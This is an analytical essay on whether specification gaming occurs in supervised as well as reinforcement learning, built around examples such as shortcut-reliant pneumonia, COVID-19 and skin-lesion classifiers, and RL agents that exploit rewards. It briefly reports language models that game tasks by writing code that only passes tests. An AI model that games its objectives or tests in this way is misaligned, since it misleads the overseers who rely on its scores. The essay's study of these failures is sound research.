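# Whether specification gaming occurs in supervised learning as well as in reinforcement learning

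## What counts as gaming a specification in each kind of training

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but does not achieve what the objective's designer intended. AI researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program collected points by steering its boat in circles and never finished the race. Supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce given answers, has produced results that look similar. Some models built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the image. Whether this counts as gaming depends partly on what the models did and partly on what one takes the specification to be.

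### The objective in supervised and in reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, engineers might train a program to pick out the tiles of a street photograph that contain a traffic light, a task familiar from CAPTCHA tests. They collect several thousand tiles, and people label each one "yes" or "no". The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes a tile and outputs a guess. A formula called the loss function measures the error between the guess and the label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds, the model matches most of the labels. Engineers then usually check it on a test set of tiles that they kept out of training.

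Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system without giving it correct answers to copy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. As the robot tries movements, a reward function adds points when a movement brings the mug closer to the sink and subtracts points when the mug breaks. Training makes the movements that led to high totals more likely. The result is a policy, a function from what the robot observes to what it does. The robot's movements determine which situations it meets, and so which data it learns from.

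Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe supervised learning and reinforcement learning in the same terms. Training selects a function *f* with parameters θ according to a score *s*(*f*_θ, *D*_train). For a classifier, *f* maps images to labels and *D*_train is the set of labelled images. For an RL agent, *f* maps observations to actions, and *D*_train is typically a record of situations, actions, rewards and the situations that followed. In both cases, the score depends on the scoring rule and the data it is applied to, and a designer can get either wrong.

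A classifier's objective depends on its training data as well as its loss function, and much of the dispute arises because people tend to think of the loss function alone. The loss function is usually unobjectionable, since it only penalizes errors. But in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2021) point out that the designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, while the objective is to misclassify the fewest images in one particular set of image-label pairs. If that set is misleading, the objective is flawed even if the loss function is sensible.

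Rudner and Toner give the example of a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had previously hired, using similarity to those résumés as a proxy for being a strong candidate. After several months, the engineers found that the tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner say only that this could be seen as misspecification. Their caution seems unnecessary if the training data are part of the objective, since a model that reproduced the old hiring pattern did well on the only objective it was given.

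Writers on RL already define the specification this broadly in their own field. In *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the "task specification" to include the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. Their definition therefore covers a simulated robot that was rewarded for moving and exploited a fault in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. If a faulty simulator counts as a faulty specification, there is little reason to exclude a faulty dataset.

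### Definitions that settle part of the answer

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their leading example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The definition is not limited to RL, though nearly every example in the post comes from it. They also concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from flipped blocks to AlphaGo's celebrated "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that they have no objective way to tell undesirable solutions from desirable ones.

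In 2018 Victoria Krakovna announced a public list of cases in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018). The list covers RL agents that hack a reward function, evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function, "etc.", so it is open to any method of optimisation. (An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-scoring candidates of each generation and makes altered copies of them; the fitness function is the score.) But Krakovna calls the category somewhat vague and reserves it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A robot's somersaulting is clearly a hack, but a classifier that relies on the wrong corner of an image still produces plausible labels with a plausible error rate, so it looks merely mediocre until somebody investigates.

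Other definitions settle whether specification gaming occurs in supervised learning, but these answers don't describe how the systems behave. One widely circulated definition, quoted in the forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, applies only to an AI "trained with reinforcement learning". Under that definition, nothing a supervised model does, including one that reads X-rays, can count as specification gaming. Rudner and Toner refer to machine learning algorithms in general, so one clear case from supervised learning is enough to show that it occurs there.

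The forum post is more useful for distinguishing two phenomena that both go by the names "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which its author treats as synonyms. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly but that the developers would have preferred it not to. Nobody can diagnose this from behaviour alone, because it also depends on the reward used in training and the reward the developers had in mind. In *task gaming*, a trained language model cheats on a task that a user sets it in words, for instance by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Task gaming can result from a misspecified reward, but the post also mentions models that began to do it after training on documents about reward hacking. A language model's cheating is therefore not by itself evidence against the kind of training that produced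 the model.

The post also contains the best short objection to stretching the term. In a footnote, its author argues that one could assign an implicit reward to any training process, including ordinary supervised training, and then count every undesired behaviour as exploitation of that reward, but that this would be unnatural and "unhelpfully broad". The worry is fair, but we can answer it by keeping the half of the definition that requires the behaviour to score *well* on the objective as written. A classifier that confuses cats and dogs at random on its own training images isn't gaming the specification, because it scores badly on that objective.

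### A classifier that was not one

A short description can mislead readers about the kind of training, as one entry in Krakovna's list does. It describes neural networks that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous by exploiting the alternating order of the examples, without learning any features of the input images. This sounds like supervised learning, with an image classifier trained on a badly ordered dataset.

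The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. The experiment behind it was published in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015). The published set-up used no images. Each network had ten inputs: eight indicated which food item was present, and two signalled reward or punishment after the network had "eaten" something nutritious or poisonous. A single output determined whether the network ate the item or ignored it. An evolutionary algorithm shaped the wiring over 20,000 generations. The experimenters reassigned the poison at random for every simulated lifetime, so within that lifetime each network had to learn which foods were safe from reward and punishment, without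 a label for each item.

Lehman and colleagues report that in an early version of the experiment, some networks performed very well with almost no connections and ignored even most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could reverse its most recent reward, eating one item and leaving the next, without any information about what the item was. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order, as they did in the published experiment.

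So the case is not supervised learning, but its flaw is the kind that troubles supervised learning, an accidental regularity in how people had arranged the examples. Anyone who looked at the sequence before training began could have seen it. A verdict on "RL" or "supervised learning" that does not distinguish where a flaw is from how the system was trained will be wrong about cases like this one.

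### Gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues would class many classifier failures as goal misgeneralisation instead of specification gaming. They use the term for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to an unintended goal. By "goal" they mean a task that the behaviour can be viewed as carrying out, so the system need not want anything. The training feedback in these cases is correct as far as it goes but leaves more than one possibility open. In specification gaming, by contrast, the feedback is wrong because the behaviour that scores best is undesirable.

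The standard illustration is from RL. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin, which by default is always at the far right. Shah and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the coin moves after training. With the coin in the middle of the level, the agent ran to the right-hand end and typically ignored the coin. The agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it had only been bumping into coins on its way. When they instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in the default training levels the agent could earn it just by going right.

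An appendix to the paper extends this reading to image classifiers, including the pneumonia detectors. In its simplest case, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using only pictures of wolves with snow in them. The classifier labeled any picture with snow as a wolf. Snow here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the feature the designer wanted the classifier to use. Every training label was correct, so on this view the feedback was incomplete rather than wrong, and the case belongs with CoinRun.

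That is a reasonable description, but it depends on how much the designer wrote down. If the designer tests the classifier on held-out photographs from the same collection, the wolves there stand on snow too, and the snow detector passes. It has then met every criterion the designer stated, in training and in testing, and exactly fits the description "scores well on the objective without doing what was wanted". If the test set instead contains wolves on grass, the snow detector fails. The designer's written standard was sound, but training did not ensure that the classifier would meet it, so goal misgeneralisation is the better name. The classifier is the same in both cases, but the practical difference is large because in the first case nobody learns of the fault before people start to use the classifier.

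Shortcuts also shouldn't all be treated as ties between a good solution and a bad one, because a shortcut can score higher than the intended solution. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs show wolves on snow, the other half show huskies without snow, and the animal is too blurred to recognise in 100 of them. A model that looks only at the animal gets the 900 clear photographs right and guesses about half of the rest correctly, for a total of about 950. A model that detects only snow gets all 1,000 right. The objective ranks the unintended solution above the intended one, as it did in the boat race, where circling earned more points than racing. By the test that Shah and colleagues propose, this is a flawed specification. A shortcut is a case of underspecification only if the intended feature would have been enough for the full score, and real images are often blurred, cropped or ambiguous.

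### What the published collections can show

An April 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. About 30 involve RL, about 25 involve evolutionary algorithms, and seven involve other methods, such as the rule-discovering program Eurisko or a search program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, though a few entries could be classified differently. None is an ordinary classifier trained by supervised learning. The three closest entries are the mushroom networks, an image-translation model that hid data in its output, and a genetic algorithm for image classification that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. The source for the hard-drive story is a Hacker News comment.

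The count can't show that specification gaming is rare in supervised learning, because nobody recorded how many systems of each kind people trained and examined with equal care. The entries came through earlier lists and a submission form, so the count depends on which cases people reported. Evolutionary algorithms have nearly as many entries as RL because researchers in that field wrote their stories down, and 14 of the 25 or so evolutionary cases come from the anecdote collection by Lehman and colleagues. The spreadsheet also links at the top to a separate list for goal misgeneralisation, where a reader of Shah and colleagues would put the snow detector. The newest original source in the copy dates from 2021, so the copy has almost nothing on language models.

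Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, have since published a successor to the evolutionary collection that covers all of machine learning. They state that models trained with RL are "exceptionally prone" to behaviours that hack the objective or break the constraints developers set. They cite three earlier works for this, including the 2020 DeepMind post, which does not compare RL with supervised learning.

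Their own evidence is 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and ten from the public record. They circulated a call through their networks and on social media, and wrote directly to some researchers who had told them a suitable story before or who they thought might have one. The call asked for occasions on which AI surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. Its examples were a hacked reward function, a loophole in an environment or experimental design, and goal misgeneralisation. Most of the new accounts come firsthand from the scientists involved, and the editors contacted the people behind some of the older ones for details, so the collection is good evidence that the events happened. It is a poor guide to how often they happen, because an agent that does something absurd on a screen makes a better story than a classifier with a suspicious accuracy. The first four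 anecdotes, including AlphaGo's Move 37, are successes rather than cases of gaming.

RL may well be more prone to specification gaming than supervised learning. Its trial and error reaches situations that no designer laid out, where it can find loopholes. Training on a fixed dataset has no such way of finding them. This argument is based on how RL works, and the collections of examples neither confirm it nor count against it.

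### Four questions for each case

The labels overlap and the counts are misleading, so the details of a case matter more than its category. Four questions cover most of these details.

1. *Does the behaviour score well on the objective as written?* The objective here includes the data and labels, or the environment, as well as the formula. If the score is poor, the system has failed in some more ordinary way.

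2. *What did the designer want instead?* This has to be specific enough that someone could check it. For the food-eating networks it was learning, within a lifetime, which items were poisonous. Where nobody can say what the intended behaviour would have looked like, calling the actual behaviour a hack is a matter of taste.

3. *Was the flaw already in the data, or did the system's own trials find it?* The alternating order of the foods and the snow behind the wolves existed before training, and a person could have discovered them by inspection. A loop that pays better than finishing the race may lie in a part of the game that no one had visited until the agent went there.

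4. *Does the score survive on new data?* It matters which new data. The snow detector does well on more pictures from the same collection and fails on wolves photographed in summer, so a better-chosen test would expose it. The circling boat would go on earning its points in every new round of the same game, and there a further test that reports only the score will find nothing wrong.

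## Medical image classifiers that read the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital that took it. Technicians lay a metal marker on the patient to tell left from right, and scanners and image-processing software differ between hospitals. These traces predict pneumonia if one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, even though they have nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined how well neural networks trained to find pneumonia worked at hospitals that had supplied none of their training images.

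### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient network run by Indiana University. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels was also more liberal, counting an image as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

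The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test images, and they used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

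| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it ranked patients about as well as the network trained there alone. After outside review, the researchers added a comparison that shows why the pooled figure is a poor measure of how well the network detects pneumonia. They ranked patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without using any images, and got an AUC of 0.861.

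A network can easily identify the hospital from the image. A separate network trained to do this correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped but weren't necessary. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

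### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals supply 10,000 images each. At hospital A, 34% of the patients are ill, which makes 3,400 ill and 6,600 healthy. At hospital B, 1% are ill, which makes 100 ill and 9,900 healthy. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low score.

To find its AUC, draw one ill and one healthy patient at random from the pooled data:

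- The ill patient comes from A with probability 3,400 / 3,500 = 0.971, and the healthy patient comes from B with probability 9,900 / 16,500 = 0.600. The classifier ranks the pair correctly when both of these happen, which has probability 0.971 × 0.600 = 0.583.
- Both patients come from the same hospital with probability 0.971 × 0.400 + 0.029 × 0.600 = 0.406. These pairs are ties and count half, which adds 0.203.
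- In the remaining 1% or so of pairs, the ill patient comes from B and the healthy one from A. The classifier ranks these the wrong way round, and they add nothing.

The AUC is 0.583 + 0.203 = 0.786. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 and the classifier is useless to doctors at either one. The NIH supplied more than twice as many images as Mount Sinai in the real test set, and the same calculation with those proportions gives about 0.86, in line with the figure Zech and colleagues report.

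The cue also inflates the AUC of a classifier that does detect disease in the lungs. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital, and all its scores at A are raised until every patient there ranks above every patient at B, its pooled AUC becomes 0.583 + 0.75 × 0.406, or about 0.89, even though its ranking of patients within each hospital is unchanged.

### Why training picks up the cue

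The pneumonia networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. If the network gives an image a probability *p* of showing disease, the loss is −log *p* when the patient is ill and −log(1 − *p*) when the patient is healthy, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. In the two-hospital example, 17.5% of all patients are ill. A network that has learned nothing does best by predicting 17.5% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.464 (with natural logarithms). A network that recognises only the hospital can predict 34% at A and 1% at B, and its average loss is 0.349, a quarter lower.

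Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, pushes each image's score in a standard classifier up or down in proportion to the label minus the prediction, where the label is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. If the network starts by predicting 0.175 for everyone, this difference averages 0.34 − 0.175 = +0.165 at A and 0.01 − 0.175 = −0.165 at B. Any parameter that responds to a trace of the hospital is therefore pushed in much the same direction from batch to batch, and the pushes cancel out only when the predictions average 34% at A and 1% at B.

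Training also adjusts the parameters in response to signs of pneumonia, but these signs can be subtle, and the researchers had shrunk every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes some useful detail. Even a network that has learned all it can from the lungs will lower its loss further by considering the hospital in doubtful cases, just as the snow helped with blurred photos of wolves.

### Whether the pneumonia network used the cue

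A network could recognise the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. The pooled score of 0.931 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network trained only on Mount Sinai images also scored higher on the pooled images (0.862) than on either hospital's alone. With no NIH images in its training data, it could not have learned how disease rates differed between the two hospitals. Its pooled score may have been higher because Mount Sinai's inpatients looked sicker, or because it had learned to associate portable scanners with pneumonia.

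Zech and colleagues therefore drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.860 and 0.650. With 9.9% and 0.1%, they were 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing this last split, so that the NIH had the higher rate, gave 0.849 and 0.683. When the hospital helped predict the disease, the network did better on new images from the two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana.

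This is good evidence that the networks exploited differences between hospitals. The evidence that this made them *worse* elsewhere is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error for the Indiana scores overlap. In the main comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. The phrase "instead of the disease" in this section's title is therefore too strong, since the networks used signs of the disease to some extent as well as signs of the hospital. The clearest damage was that the test result became a less reliable measure of how well they detected pneumonia.

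A misleading test result can still harm patients. The researchers set a threshold on each test set so that the network would catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening program might. On the pooled images, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia. On the Indiana images, it cleared 23% and wrongly flagged the other 77%. A hospital that bought the system based on the pooled figure would have expected far fewer false alarms than the network produced on the Indiana images.

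The problem can also occur when a network is trained and used at a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after reviewing images by hand.

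### COVID-19 and the edited X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built classifiers from training data in which one source supplied all the positive images and another supplied all the negative ones. This is the extreme case of the two-hospital example, with disease rates of 100% and 0%. A classifier that recognises the source gets a perfect score on this data, so further training doesn't push it to learn anything from the lungs.

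In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers to find out what they relied on. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The second took both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to leave less room for shortcuts, but the negatives still came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times. The networks reached AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the sources they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

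A fall like this could have other causes, and the researchers tested several. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also appeared when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which made the two datasets' definitions of the disease more alike.

They then tried to identify the shortcuts. First, they made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. Second, they trained a separate pair of networks to turn negative images into convincing positives and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers and text.

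The third step was to edit the X-rays by hand to test directly whether a feature affected the network's output. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of disease for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimate. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. But the published figures are for single images, and some of the edits did not change the classification. The estimate for the positive image that received the negative marker stayed at about 99%, and the estimate for the patient with the moved shoulders stayed below 1%.

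The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. They measured a loss of about half the performance on images from outside hospitals, but their argument about the rest is indirect. A network can also recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If such features are associated with COVID-19 in both places, they will raise the score on the outside images too. A network can therefore do well at another hospital while still relying on a shortcut, although testing there can reveal one.

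### Rulers and ink on skin lesions

Accounts of shortcuts in medicine often include a skin-cancer classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, supposedly because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. The usual citation is a three-page article, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). The story is plausible but anecdotal, and the controlled experiments on skin lesions used other classifiers.

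In one of these experiments, researchers photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without marks from a surgical skin pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports the results for a classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. It wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with ink. The lesions were the same, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase. The classifier still flagged every melanoma in the inked photographs, so the likely harm is unnecessary worry and surgery. The conjectured explanation is that melanomas in the training images more often had ink around them.

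Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, come closest to testing the ruler story. They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to photographs of 130 lesions and ran them through a commercially available classifier. Without a scale bar, it correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles as benign rather than melanoma. With four of the six scale bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The other two caused no such drop, so the ruler story is true of this classifier with some scale bars, but not of rulers in general.

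### Remedies and what they fix

The X-ray and skin studies above, published from 2018 to 2021, tested networks built for a fixed list of diagnoses. They do not establish how larger models first trained on many kinds of medical data behave. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a continuing problem and a major reason why radiology had so few clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic. It also says that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. These statements summarise earlier research and are not based on new measurements.

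Better-chosen data is the best-supported remedy. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, equalizing disease rates removed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals but also lowered the headline score. The balanced network scored lower in Indiana (0.732) than the network trained on the full, unbalanced data (0.815), possibly because balancing meant discarding most of the images. Collecting balanced data from the start avoids this loss. The COVID-19 researchers told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. They had also found that changing the data made a sizeable difference, while changing the network's design made little.

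Developers can check a dataset for shortcuts before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one cue, such as image sharpness. If such a detector can tell the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can find only shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

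Another approach is to change the training. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier so that its predictions would not depend on whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. On images from an outside hospital, it did better than an ordinary classifier and earlier methods for dealing with such cues. But the designers have to name the cue in advance. Training a network not to use an image's source, a related idea, fails for the COVID-19 datasets because the source determines the diagnosis, so the network could not discard information about one without discarding information about the other.

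Removing the cue from the image can work when the cue lies outside the area needed for the diagnosis. In the surgical-ink experiment, cropping the inked photographs to the lesion reduced false alarms from 58 to three. This was fewer than the 17 in the photographs without ink, so cropping must have removed other distractions too. Cropping would not help with X-rays in which most regions of the image reveal the hospital.

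### Bad data or a badly specified objective

The pneumonia networks fit the definition of specification gaming fairly well. The network trained on both hospitals scored highly on the objective as written, including on new images from the same two hospitals. Its designers wanted a network that recognises pneumonia from the lungs at any hospital, and testing it within a single hospital and at new ones shows whether it does. The flaw existed before training began, and counting the cases at each hospital would have revealed it, although the traces that identified the hospital were harder to spot.

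Whether using the hospital is a mistake depends on the designers' aim. A doctor on a ward full of pneumonia patients is right to suspect pneumonia more readily. If the designers had wanted to estimate the probability of disease for patients at these two hospitals only, taking account of the hospital would have served that aim.

Training data are part of a classifier's objective, so learning to recognise the hospital instead of the disease can be described as specification gaming. Many engineers would just call it bad data, but every label in the two-hospital example is correct. The data are bad only in the sense that a high score on them is not what the designers wanted. The remedies are consistent with calling this gaming, since balancing the data and penalising the use of a cue both change the objective.

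The other common diagnosis is poor generalisation, which describes the drop in Indiana well enough. Shah and colleagues would class such cases as goal misgeneralisation. The networks did not overfit in the usual sense of memorising their training images and failing on new ones, because all the scores above come from images not used in training. The objection is right that the networks did not search for a loophole, since people created it when they pooled the hospitals' images. That makes the flaw easier to find and fix than many in reinforcement learning, but the training still rewarded the wrong thing.

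Some shortcuts would generalise to other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so tubes are common in X-rays labelled with that condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network might score well at every hospital where patients had been treated before their X-ray, but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

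## Photo classifiers that rely on watermarks, texture and invisible patterns

Photographs of everyday objects also carry traces of where they came from. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for training and testing image classifiers, about a fifth of the horse pictures have a small text tag naming their source. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found that one classifier used this tag to recognise horses, much as the pneumonia networks used traces of the hospital.

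### The source tag on the horse pictures

The researchers compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a photograph by statistics of its small patches. Both scored very well on test images of horses, so the scores did not reveal that they recognised horses in different ways.

The difference appeared in heat maps that the researchers made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs to each step according to how much they contributed. Every pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score. For the deep network, the largest shares fell on the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they fell on the lower left corner of the picture, where the tag was.

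The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The tags had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through a whole dataset of this size. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heat maps, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It showed that the Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The program also revealed that the deep network had learned to use padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network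 accepts only square images, so others need padding at the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand.

The Fisher-vector classifier's test score overstated how well it recognised horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect it to miss horses in real-world photographs. That may be too pessimistic, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier presumably recognised many of them by other means.

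The same paper describes a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari pinball. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have registered a tilt and ended the turn. The researchers discuss the horse classifier and the pinball player together as systems whose scores hid what people would call cheating. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats "Clever Hans" behaviour as another name for relying on a shortcut.

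### The tank story

A much older story, probably false, illustrates the same problem. In one common version, researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests. It classified every held-out photograph correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

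The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of this story for the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source. The versions differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks appear in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud, while in another, someone had developed two rolls of film differently. The story probably began with a question from the audience at a conference in the early 1960s. Half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggesting that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have confirmed his suspicion. Researchers on one tank project of that period were already working on ways to remove differences in brightness from their images.

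Branwen also lists real cases, one of which could replace the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects. Photographing the specimens in random order would have prevented this.

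### Texture and shape

Fur and skin are part of the animal, unlike a tag or a bubble, so it is less obvious that a classifier does anything wrong by relying on them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by surface texture. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. They were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

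The researchers made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images by giving an object from one category the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape only 22.1% of the time and the texture the rest. Three other networks chose the shape between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, so a substantial share of answers matched neither shape nor texture. These percentages exclude those answers.

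Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training task caused the reliance on texture. An earlier type of network can use only small patches of an image, without knowing how they fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of the task can therefore be done without the shape of the whole object. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of the cue-conflict cases.

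A network trained on both kinds of image, then further trained on ordinary photographs alone, was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than one given standard training (76.7% against 76.1%, counting only the first guess). Training on shape as well therefore did not lower its accuracy, and the original objective did not specify which cue to use.

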